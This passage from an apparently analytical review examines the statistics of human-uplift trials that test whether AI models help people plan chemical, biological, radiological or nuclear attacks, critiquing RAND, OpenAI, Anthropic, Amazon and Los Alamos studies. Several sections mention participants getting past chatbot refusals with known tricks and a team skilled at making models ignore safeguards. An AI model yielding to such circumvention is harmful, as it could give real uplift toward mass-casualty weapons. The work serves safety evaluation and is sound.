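To allow for dropout, researchers commonly divide the required number by the share of people they expect to stay. Hong and colleagues aimed for 160 participants to end up with 150, an allowance of about 6%. Of the 153 people enrolled, 25 (16%) left early or missed too many sessions, and counting them as non-completers lowered both success rates and narrowed the gap between them. If 16% of each arm had dropped out and everything else had gone to plan, the rates would have been 15.8% and 33.9%, and the formula would have given 93 people per arm, whereas dividing 72 by 0.84 gives only 86.

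Contamination also raises the required sample size, which is roughly proportional to 1/(*a* − *c*)², where *a* and *c* are the shares of the AI arm and the control arm that use AI. If 80% of the AI arm and 10% of the controls use AI, the study needs about twice as many people as it would with perfect compliance. Spending on supervision may increase statistical power more than spending on recruitment.

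### Several outcomes and subgroups

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to correct for testing several outcomes, divides α by the number of tests. With five outcomes, α for each test falls from 5% to 1%, and keeping 80% power for each requires about 49% more participants. With twelve outcomes, it requires about 75% more. The correction is stricter than necessary when outcomes tend to rise and fall together, as they often do when the same people perform related tasks.

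The number of tests can grow quickly, as it does in the study by Gupta and colleagues. Expert graders judged plans in four weapon domains on nine metrics, such as accuracy and likelihood of success, and the study measured two kinds of uplift (help in writing a plan from scratch and help in revising one). Testing every combination would take 72 tests. If the model had no effect, three or four of them would be significant by chance at the 5% level. Gupta and colleagues limit this problem by fixing their criteria before the study and requiring effects to be large enough to matter as well as statistically significant.

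Researchers disagree about how strictly to correct for multiple comparisons. Hong and colleagues named one primary outcome and did not correct the tests on individual tasks, because each task reflected a distinct skill and correction would have been "overly conservative". Vaccaro and colleagues favor lenient corrections in misuse research, since a strict one can hide a real risk, and they ask researchers to publish both raw and corrected p-values. Publishing both takes little effort and lets readers apply their own standard. But the raw value may be below 5% when the corrected one is above it, so a developer has to specify in advance which one its decision rule uses.

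If the rule requires uplift on every outcome, the problem becomes missed uplift instead of false alarms. Gupta and colleagues' criteria require detecting uplift across key elements of an attack plan. Suppose a model really helps with five independent elements and the study has 80% power for each. The chance of detecting uplift on all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. This rule needs no correction for false alarms, but the study needs about 96% power on each element to have an 80% chance of detecting uplift on all five.

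Testing whether an effect differs between two subgroups takes about four times the sample needed to detect the main effect, according to the 2026 guidelines. Each subgroup contains half the participants, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The factor of four assumes that the difference between subgroups is as large as the main effect. If it is half as large, the factor is sixteen. A study barely big enough to detect uplift is therefore too small to show whether novices gain more than experts.

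### When people work in teams

Teams may represent some threats better than individuals do, but teammates share information and mistakes, so their results are not independent. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between teams. It is 0 if teammates are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all get the same result. For teams of *m* people, the required sample grows by the design effect:

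design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × intraclass correlation.

With teams of three and a correlation of 0.5 between teammates' scores, the design effect is 2. A study of 150 people in 50 teams then provides as much information as a study of 75 people working alone. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires 126 people per arm, or 42 teams, instead of 63 people working alone.

If each team hands in a single plan, the sample size is the number of teams. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND study of biological attack planning with 15 teams. A comparison of seven teams with eight could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more in team scores, so a non-significant result from a study of that size is weak evidence of no effect.

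Researchers sometimes assign each group as a whole to one arm to prevent spillover. If colleagues or classmates would share advice, this keeps the AI's help out of the control arm, but the design effect then applies. For *m* = 20 and a within-group correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much advice people would otherwise have shared.

### Small counts

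The formulas above assume that the difference between arms follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when only a few people succeed. This is why Hong and colleagues switched to Fisher's exact test.

Exact tests usually have a true false-alarm rate below the nominal 5%, because the number of successes must be a whole number and there may be no possible result exactly at 5%. This also lowers their power. A common approximation to compensate is to add 2 ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁) people to each arm, which is about 9 extra for Hong and colleagues' planning figures and about 30 for the doubling from 6.6%.

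With 5 successes among 76 controls, the LLM arm would have needed 13 successes among 77 people to reach one-sided significance at 5%. Thirteen gives a p-value of 0.041, while twelve gives 0.064. The observed success rate with LLMs therefore had to be at least 2.6 times the rate without them. Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the observed control rate, their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3.

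Small counts cause particular problems for ratios. Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure of uplift. When performance without AI is zero, the ratio is infinite, and they take this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. That makes sense if the true success rate without AI is zero, but a small sample can easily contain no successes when the true rate is several percent. If 1 of 50 people succeeds with AI and none of 50 without, the ratio is infinite but the one-sided p-value is 0.5. With no successes in the group without AI, the group with AI would need 5 for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

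Some laboratory studies will never have enough participants for tests like these to be useful. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a small pilot that lacked the statistical power for significant results, and argues that future studies should focus on the mechanisms of uplift rather than mainly on significance. Close observation of a few people can show where they get stuck, what they ask the AI and which safeguards might stop them, but not how much more often people succeed with the AI, which safety thresholds usually require.

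### Reading a null result

A non-significant result is most informative when researchers report the confidence interval and readers check its upper end. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the interval for the risk ratio reached 2.62, but the interval for the risk difference reached only 6.9 percentage points. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence against the 21.6-point increase it was designed to detect, though it had too few successes to rule out a doubling of the success rate. Whether this is reassuring depends on whether the safety decision is based on extra successes per hundred people or on the ratio.

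If none of the *n* people in the AI arm succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the true success rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. This rule of three holds because the chance that all *n* people fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true success rate, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. The limit is 6% with 50 people and 1% with 300. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 people, all of them failing. The same limit applies to uplift in percentage points, which can't exceed the AI arm's success rate.

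A more formal approach is to choose a margin in advance and test whether the data exclude uplift above it. Medical researchers do this in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an old one by more than a set margin. In a misuse study, researchers assume that uplift is at least as large as the margin and reject that assumption only if the upper end of the confidence interval falls below it. An equivalence test adds a second margin to rule out a large negative effect as well. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing before anyone claims that a model is safe, and the 2026 guidelines suggest it when researchers expect a small effect or none.

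Ruling out uplift can take more people than detecting it. If the model gives no uplift and the true success rate is 6.6% in both arms, ruling out an increase of 10 points with 90% power and a one-sided α of 5% takes about 106 people per arm. Ruling out an increase of 6.6 points, a doubling, takes about 242 per arm, and ruling out 5 points takes about 422. If the model actually adds 5 points, ruling out an increase of 10 takes about 560 people per arm, because the true increase is much closer to the one being ruled out.

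Under an ordinary significance test, a developer can benefit from running a small study, because it will usually find "no significant uplift" whatever the model can do. If the test is instead whether uplift above a margin can be excluded, a small study will usually fail to exclude it, so anyone who wants to claim safety has to recruit enough people.

A careless study can still wrongly appear to rule out uplift. Contamination, unmotivated participants and tasks that nearly everyone fails all shrink the difference between the arms, which makes it easier to conclude that any uplift is below the chosen margin. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the upper limit of 6.9 points is low partly because so few people in either arm finished. If the tasks were harder than the real obstacles an attacker faces, that limit would be weak evidence about how much AI could help the attacker. A claim to have excluded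 uplift therefore needs separate evidence that the study could have detected it, such as evidence that participants used the AI and that someone with good help could do the task.

### False alarms and missed dangers

The usual settings of 5% for α and 20% for β make a miss four times as likely as a false alarm. That is reasonable if a false alarm is the worse mistake, as when a drug company claims that a useless drug works. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the priorities should be inverted for a model that might help someone cause mass casualties, because missing the danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend α of 5% and power of 95%. In a two-sided test, this takes about 66% more people than 80% power does.

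Their settings only make the two error rates equal, though. A real inversion would accept more false alarms than misses, and it need not require more participants. A one-sided test with α of 20% and power of 95% needs the same number of people as one with α of 5% and power of 80%, because the formula depends only on the sum of *z*α and *z*β.

The best α depends on how bad each kind of error is. In this example, each study has 86 people per arm, and one in five of the models tested is dangerous. A dangerous model would raise the success rate from 20% to 40%, and a harmless one would leave it unchanged. The losses below are averages per study, with one false alarm counted as 1.

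| One-sided α | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Average cost if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | Average cost if a miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 12.5% | 4% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 2% | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The 5% threshold is the best of the four if the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, 12.5% is best and the strictest threshold is by far the worst. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On the effect of flexible adjustment of the p value significance threshold*, examined a similar idea for clinical trials, using simulations to compare fixed thresholds of 0.05 and 0.005 with one that minimises the weighted sum of the two errors.

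Nobody knows precisely how much harm each kind of error does or what share of models are dangerous. False alarms can delay a useful product, lead to safeguards that block legitimate biologists, and make people less willing to believe the next warning. A high α is easiest to defend when the first response to an alarm is mild, such as a larger study or temporary restrictions. Gupta and colleagues distinguish between preliminary screening signals and confirmed determinations of risk. Many false alarms are acceptable in a screening study, provided that the confirming study uses new data.

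### A threshold of 0.005

The 2026 guidelines give three reasons for their significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects: the field is young, researchers have many choices in how to analyse their data, and early false positives could set bad precedents. The guidelines would allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

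In a 2018 paper, Benjamin and colleagues proposed the stricter threshold for scientific discoveries in general. *Problems and alternatives of testing significance using null hypothesis and P-value*, a review for food researchers, reports their estimate that it would cut false positives from 33% of significant results to 5%. Those figures hold if only one in eleven tested effects is real and studies never miss a real one. Out of 110 tested effects, 10 would then be real and significant, and 5 of the other 100 would be significant by chance at the 0.05 threshold, so 5 of the 15 significant results would be false. But if half of all tested effects are real, the ordinary threshold already keeps false positives to about 5% of significant results. It seems unlikely that only one in eleven capable models gives people any help, so this argument is weaker for uplift studies than for speculative science.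 The worry about flexible analysis remains, though preregistration addresses it more directly than a stricter threshold does.

Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 requires many more participants. *Statistical significance*, an article on medical imaging research, puts the increase at 70% for a two-sided comparison of separate groups with 80% power, and 88% for a one-sided one. When Leung, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of lowering the study design significance threshold to 0.005*, applied the lower threshold to the designs of 125 mid-stage cancer trials, the median increase was 111%, with 2.65 more years of recruitment. The increase may have been larger because such trials often start from thresholds looser than 0.05. A long delay is especially damaging for uplift studies, since the model under test may be obsolete before recruitment ends. Planning for an effect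 of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations at the 0.005 threshold, as the guidelines advise, takes between 334 and 592 people in total, about three to five times as many as the median study had.

If researchers adopt the 0.005 threshold without recruiting more people, they will miss more real effects. Hong and colleagues' original plan gave a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. With the same number of people and a two-sided threshold of 0.005, the chance would have been about 55%. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* reports that, of 22,500 medical trials with a median of 82 participants, 28.5% were significant at 0.05 and 14.2% at 0.005. The data can't show how many of the results that were significant at 0.05 but not at 0.005 reflected real effects.

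*How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence* objects that the proposal disregards the trade-off between the two kinds of error, and that α should depend on the sample size. Another objection, which the food-research review attributes to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, is that effects that pass a stricter test may be more exaggerated. In a study with 50 people per arm and true success rates of 20% and 40%, the observed gap would have to be at least about 26 points to reach 0.005, so every significant result would overstate the true gap of 20 points.

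The guidelines' threshold protects against false alarms, which Vaccaro and colleagues consider less serious in misuse research than the misses their own recommendation helps prevent. Each recommendation raises the required sample by about two thirds compared with the usual settings. A study that followed both, with a two-sided α of 0.5% and 95% power, would need about two and a half times the usual number of participants.

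The conflict is less severe if a p-value below 0.005 is required for announcing a discovery but not for taking precautions. The guidelines recommend describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant. Evidence of uplift on a dangerous task with a p-value of 0.02 would then be too weak to establish that the model helps people, but it could still justify a developer adding safeguards while a larger study runs.

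## Trials of written plans and information tasks with separate groups

In many misuse trials, participants write answers to questions about stages of an attack, or a plan for a whole attack, and experts score the writing. These trials involve no laboratory work, so they cost less and can cover steps that would be too dangerous to carry out. The early trials tested models that are now obsolete, but the arguments over how to interpret their results apply equally to newer trials.

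### An exercise without a control group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, spent an hour trying to get GPT-4 and several other chatbots to help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate pathogens, pointed to published methods and suggested ways to obtain materials. Two groups used known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

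Soice and colleagues concluded from the exercise that LLMs would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. The exercise can't support so strong a claim. Nobody attempted the task with the internet alone, so it gives a rough picture of Y(1), what people can do with the AI, but no estimate of Y(0), what they could have done without it. The participants could also use search engines on their own devices and had already heard experts talk about biological risks. Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They called the work a qualitative classroom exercise without preregistration or detailed records, and conceded that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process.

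### RAND's planning teams

A few months later, researchers at RAND added the missing control group. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports on 12 teams of three who played attackers in four scenarios, each with its own attacker, aims and resources. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B. RAND withheld the models' names, but both were available in the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write its plan. RAND aimed to give every team a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of LLMs, so the participants were not novices.

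Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. They scored separately, discussed their disagreements at a two-day meeting, and then gave final scores. The main outcome, called viability, was the geometric mean of the two feasibility scores (the square root of their product). This penalises uneven plans. For example, scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.

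| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with an LLM scored on average 0.22 points lower than the four without (p = 0.64). Combining the two kinds of feasibility with an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean gives the same gap.

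A later table of uplift studies by Gupta and colleagues lists this one as having 15 teams. That is the correct total, but the p-value comes from the 12 teams in the main comparison. With four teams in one group and eight in the other, the experiment was very small and had 80% power only to detect a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations or more. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of LLM access from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. For LLM A alone, the interval runs from 1.8 points worse to 2.0 better.

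Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1 point, but that is roughly the observed gap needed to reach significance. For 80% power, the true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points. They also say that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. By the usual formula, 80% power for that difference would take more than thirty times as many teams.

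The remaining three teams all worked on the third scenario with an LLM. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs. The third was skilled at getting models to ignore their safeguards but had no background in biology or operations. With LLM B, one of the operational teams scored 1.25, and the team skilled at bypassing safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. The ordinary team with the same model and scenario scored 3.24. Scores for plans made with the same model and scenario therefore differed by about 4 points, far more than the difference of 0.22 between the arms.

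Judging by the chat logs, the team's skill with LLMs does not explain its top score. Mouton and colleagues attribute the plan's biological strength mainly to careful reading of academic papers. The score may also be too high. Because the team finished late, only four experts rated its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

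Participants' impressions predicted their results poorly. The team with LLM B in the first scenario said it had got the information it needed, but it then received the lowest score of the 12. Teams with LLM A complained that the model refused many questions, and several went back to ordinary search. The study therefore tested models with their safeguards on, and participants had only brief written guidance on getting around them.

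The data from Mouton and colleagues make a large average benefit from the two models with safeguards unlikely, but leave room for a modest one. They do not support the researchers' stronger conclusion that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of LLMs available at the time. Every plan fell short of the "satisfactory" range, and the researchers acknowledge that unsuitable participants or an unrealistic exercise could have produced a null result even if LLMs were dangerous. Elsewhere, they write more cautiously that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

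### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, in which 100 people worked alone. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience. The other 50 were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. The students were more educated than OpenAI had expected, and their median age was 25. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4.

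Each participant did five written research tasks in random order, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI based the tasks on different processes and agents so that nobody could combine the answers. Supervised sessions lasted up to five hours, but the median participant finished in about three, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. OpenAI told the control arm that any use of generative AI would disqualify them. In the expert group, proctors also confiscated phones and watched participants' screens.

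A specialist scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing which arm it came from, and a second specialist checked the scores. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and asked them how difficult they had found each task.

| Average gain with GPT-4 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Access to GPT-4 had no clear effect on innovation, time taken or perceived difficulty. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 were about as accurate as experts without it.

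OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent a good deal of time trying to get past its safeguards. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'. Because the groups differed in both experience and model version, the experts' larger gain does not show that GPT-4 helps experts more than students. Neither version could browse the web or run code, which may have made both less useful.

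OpenAI compared averages with one-sided t-tests for every measure and task in each group, and found no significant differences after a Bonferroni correction. Five measures on five tasks in two groups make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.1%. With 25 people per arm, that raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.70 to 1.11 standard deviations. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without a correction.

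OpenAI kept the sample small for an ethical reason as well as to limit cost and time. Every participant in a study like this learns something about creating biological threats, and repeating the study for each new model increases the number of people with that knowledge. The usual advice to recruit more people is therefore harder to follow in misuse research than in most fields.

### Did the result give grounds for reassurance?

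OpenAI described its result as "at most a mild uplift" and said that it was too small to be conclusive. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, was more reassuring and said that the model posed "negligible additional risk". Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* collected press reactions, including a suggestion that OpenAI was playing down the danger because it was under pressure from lawmakers.

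Matthew Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics' core objection was that the Bonferroni correction had changed what counted as a significant result. The objection is reasonable. The correction is sensible for testing a claim that GPT-4 helps with one particular task out of many, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the model gives no help overall, because small gains across several tasks might fail every corrected test and still add up to a meaningful gain overall.

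Testing only total accuracy would also have been questionable if researchers had chosen that outcome after seeing its result. The footnote's claim is fairly weak evidence, since a one-sided p-value below 0.05 can correspond to a two-sided one of nearly 0.10. Researchers could have avoided most of the dispute by naming average accuracy as the primary outcome in advance.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized the reassuring reading on other grounds. OpenAI had treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern and counted how many participants reached it. More did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the increases were not statistically significant. Marcus saw "zero reason to get much comfort" from this, because the participants worked alone for a few hours, whereas real attackers could work together for a long time and learn by trial and error. He added that a null result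 for GPT-4 is not evidence about GPT-5, and that even a tiny effect could matter enormously if the harm is a pandemic.

The statistics support him on the threshold analysis. With 25 people per arm, even a fourfold increase in high scorers, from one to four, has a one-sided p-value of 0.17 on Fisher's exact test. Counting people above a threshold in groups this small will miss almost all but dramatic changes. The evidence for his argument about time is mixed. The median participant finished with nearly two hours to spare, so a longer session might not have changed most people's answers much, but people paid to complete five tasks have little reason to keep improving their answers for weeks.

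His argument about tiny effects proves less than it seems to, because no feasible experiment can exclude a tiny effect. Anyone who accepts the argument will find no trial reassuring, however large. It is a reason to look beyond trials when deciding what to do about a model, but it doesn't help researchers design a better trial.

OpenAI had already conceded much of this when it published the results. It said the study was weakened by participants working alone with limited time, warned that future systems might give malicious actors sizable help, and noted that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. It also admitted not knowing how large an increase in accuracy would be dangerous. This last problem is the most serious because a larger sample would not have solved it. Even with a precisely measured gain of 0.88 points, OpenAI would have had no rule for deciding what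 to do.

RAND's researchers found no sign that AI helped, while OpenAI thought that its unrestricted model might help experts. OpenAI suggested that the difference might come from that model, the larger sample, the scoring, or the use of individuals instead of teams. The difference could also be due to chance. RAND's interval includes a gain of 0.8 points on its 9-point scale, so the two trials may not conflict.

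### Anthropic's small groups and large ratios

According to the table by Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic ran a controlled trial for its Claude 3 models in 2024, with 30 experts across three arms, and found no significant uplift. In their text, however, they write that OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations had no control groups. This contradicts their table for both companies and is wrong about OpenAI's trial, which had a control group.

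In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its new models helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues report that people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as those without a model, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high. Each condition had only 8 to 10 people, and the table lists the analysis as descriptive, meaning it gives ratios without a significance test.

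Such ratios can be very uncertain when groups are small. Suppose each group has nine people, people without a model average 25 points out of 100, and scores in every group have a standard deviation of 20 points. A ratio of 2.53 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 4.4, and a ratio of 1.70 would have one from about 0.9 to 3.1. The larger ratio would be good evidence of some uplift but a very rough estimate of its size, while the smaller one could be due to chance.

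If the two comparisons shared one control group, both ratios would also depend on the same nine people who worked without a model. If those nine happened to be weak planners, both models would look more helpful than they are.

Unlike a risk ratio, a ratio of scores also depends on where the scale starts. Twice the success rate means twice as many people succeed, but twice the score on an expert's scale has no such interpretation. If two groups average 3 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 10, the ratio is 2. If the scale ran from 0 to 9 instead, the same answers would average 2 and 5, and the ratio would be 2.5. A ratio of 2.53 on one developer's test is therefore not comparable with a similar ratio on another's, which matters for safety frameworks that turn uplift ratios into thresholds.

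Still, the results suggest a different conclusion from the trials of 2023 and 2024, and reassurance based on GPT-4 would have been out of date within about 18 months. The models had improved a great deal, and Zhang and colleagues also found large gains for novices on written biology problems in a study that included models from 2025.

### Amazon's trial across four kinds of weapon

Gupta and colleagues published the largest of these trials, conducted at Amazon, in 2026. They invited more than 7,000 people, over 2,000 registered, and the trial ended up with 527 participants (the group sizes in their table total 531). In the chemical, biological and radiological parts, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The nuclear part had no minimum coursework requirement.

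Each participant worked alone for six hours on a plan, either for an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear part, for obtaining and smuggling material for a weapon. The researchers supplied the scenario, including the attacker's life story, the target and a budget. The AI arm used an unreleased model under a made-up name, and the control arm used an ordinary search engine. Facilitators checked every plan and deleted remarks that revealed LLM use, so that the experts scoring it would not know which arm it came from. Two technical and two operational experts rated each plan, with extra raters when their scores were far apart.

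Amazon's researchers would call uplift "material" only if at least one measure showed an effect that was significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the measure's range. The effect also had to appear both when people planned from scratch with the model and when people who had planned without it revised their work with its help. In OpenAI's study, the experts' gain of 0.88 on a scale from 1 to 10 was not significant, and at 9.8% of the range it would also have fallen just short of Amazon's 10% threshold.

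| Domain | Plans from scratch with / without the model | Expert-level instruction | Material uplift | Estimated chance of delivery: technical / operational experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 / 92 | 69% | No | 11% / 23% |
| Biological | 49 / 90 | 19% | No | 7% / 25% |
| Radiological | 35 / 85 | 68% | Yes | 23% / 25% |
| Nuclear | 46 / 89 | 26% | No | 8% / 14% |

The third column gives the share of model-assisted plans for which experts rated the model's instruction at expert level or above. The last column gives the average estimated likelihood that an attacker using a plan made or revised with the model would deliver the weapon or, in the nuclear part, the material.

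Only the radiological part met the criteria for material uplift. In the chemical part, the share of expert-level instruction was slightly higher, but the model gave people no material advantage over a search engine. A developer who looked only at the quality of the model's output would have judged the two domains equally worrying.

The negative results should be interpreted with some caution. With 49 biological plans in the AI arm and 90 in the control arm, the comparison had 80% power to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation before any correction. After correction, the difference had to be larger to give the same power. Requiring uplift in both comparisons makes it even more likely that a real effect would be missed. A model's weakness at revising existing plans doesn't hinder an attacker who starts from scratch, so strong evidence of uplift in the first comparison should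 count on its own.

In response to the radiological result, Amazon trained the model to resist the kinds of requests that had produced uplift and updated its content filters before wider release, according to Gupta and colleagues. In follow-up tests with the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is a good use of a planning trial because the decision required evidence of where the model helped, not a forecast of how many attacks would succeed.

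### From a plan to an attack

Experts can judge whether a plan leaves out a step or contains an error, and blinded scoring allows a fair comparison of these judgments between arms. Their estimates of whether the plan would work are much less reliable. In the Amazon trial, technical and operational experts answered the same question about the same biological plans. The technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while the operational experts put it at 19.6%.

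Gupta and colleagues compared the lower of the two averages with a 4% threshold derived from past biological plots and concluded that the plans fell below it. The plans would have exceeded the threshold if they had used the higher average or the midpoint. The result for this criterion therefore depended on how they combined the experts' conflicting assessments.

The historical record also suggests that the experts' estimates were too high. In the database the researchers used, none of the 42 radiological plots that seemed intended to release material caused 100 or more casualties. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about 7%. Both panels estimated 21% for the radiological plans in the trial. Those plans may have been better than past attackers' plans, especially since the researchers had supplied the target and the material. Nobody can test the estimates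 by carrying out the plans, so it is safer to treat them as scores than as probabilities.

The comparison between arms can still be valid despite this problem. If experts overestimate every plan's chances by the same factor, the ratio between arms stays the same, though the difference in percentage points grows by that factor. The ratio is biased only if the errors differ between arms, for instance because fluent writing makes a flawed plan look sound.

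The same plan can also look good or bad depending on the scoring rules. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in that part of the task. In Amazon's, experts judged each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. If a model corrected one early error and changed nothing else, OpenAI's rule could show a large gain, because the later steps would now count too, while Amazon's would show an improvement at a single stage. OpenAI's rule is closer to how a real project fails, but Amazon's gives more information about where the model helps.

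Written answers can also leave out things the participant knows. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, and suggested that people who searched the web might have found the same details without writing them down. Some of the gain in completeness may therefore reflect how much participants wrote down rather than how much they found. Amazon tried to reduce this problem by telling experts not to mark down brief plans if the author could clearly have supplied more detail, but the experts then had to guess what the author could have added.

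There is a larger gap between a good plan and the ability to carry it out. OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, even without AI. Because biological terrorism is still rare, OpenAI concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely than information to be the main obstacles. If so, better plans might lead to few additional successful attacks. RAND's scores also left out laboratory work, which Mouton and colleagues expected to be harder than planning.

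Planning trials can also underestimate uplift, because a plan written in advance gives an AI no opportunity to help when something goes wrong during execution. A person who would have written the same plan with a search engine might still benefit from a model that can diagnose a failed step. Planning trials therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on uplift in execution, and a null result doesn't rule it out.

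Cybersecurity researchers can test execution more directly. In a trial like the cybersecurity study that one interviewee described to Paskov and colleagues, participants can complete an attack in a practice environment without harming anyone. Software can record whether the attack worked, so the outcome doesn't have to depend on an expert's guess, though it still depends on how closely the environment resembles a real network. Biology researchers have no equally safe way to complete an attack, so they have to measure execution with proxy tasks, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial.

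## Trials in physical laboratories

In a laboratory trial, participants have to make an experiment work and get no credit for a written answer that only sounds right. These trials are slow and expensive. A few pilots preceded the only trial published so far that is large enough to estimate uplift with useful precision.

### The pilots

In 2025, Anthropic reported a laboratory study that a later table of uplift studies lists as having eight participants. If half of them had the AI, the result could have reached one-sided significance at 5% only when all four AI users succeeded and all four of the others failed.

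The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also done laboratory work. Hong and colleagues cite its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 among the few earlier hands-on studies, which they describe as short, as pilots with ten or fewer participants, or as both. AISI reported the same month that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. That finding does not show whether a novice could follow such a protocol.

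*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the best-documented pilot, which took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each day's work depended on the previous day's, and an instrument confirmed the final product.

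| Participants who had completed | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Day one, first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Day two, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three days, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three days, within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 2 or 3 of 5 |

The last figure is uncertain because the paper gives a total of three successful controls but reports only one success on the first attempt and one more on the second. The one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.26 for the first attempt and either 0.26 or 0.50 after two attempts, depending on which control total is right. The results are compatible with either a large benefit from the AI or none.

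The procedure was too easy for the control arm. If three of five people succeed without AI, AI can at most multiply the success rate by 1.67. The researchers had also offered a biologist's help to anyone who got stuck, for instance with writing another prompt. This let each participant attempt as much of the procedure as possible, but it makes the two arms harder to compare. A control participant who would have failed alone may have succeeded after a hint, and an AI user may have succeeded because the biologist improved the prompts.

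Watching people work produced some of the most useful observations. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but they found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix that problem, but participants complained that sorting through its long answers slowed their work.

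The Los Alamos researchers concluded that hardly anyone in the control arm should be able to finish a good protocol. They suggest making a task harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples, so that people without AI have trouble working out what is wrong. This would avoid a ceiling effect, but if researchers pick obstacles because they expect AI to be good at solving them, they will find more uplift than a typical project would show. Their other suggestion, splitting a protocol into segments that participants can attempt even after failing the previous one, seems better. It shows where the AI helps and keeps an early failure from hiding how participants do on later segments.

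### Eight weeks in a laboratory

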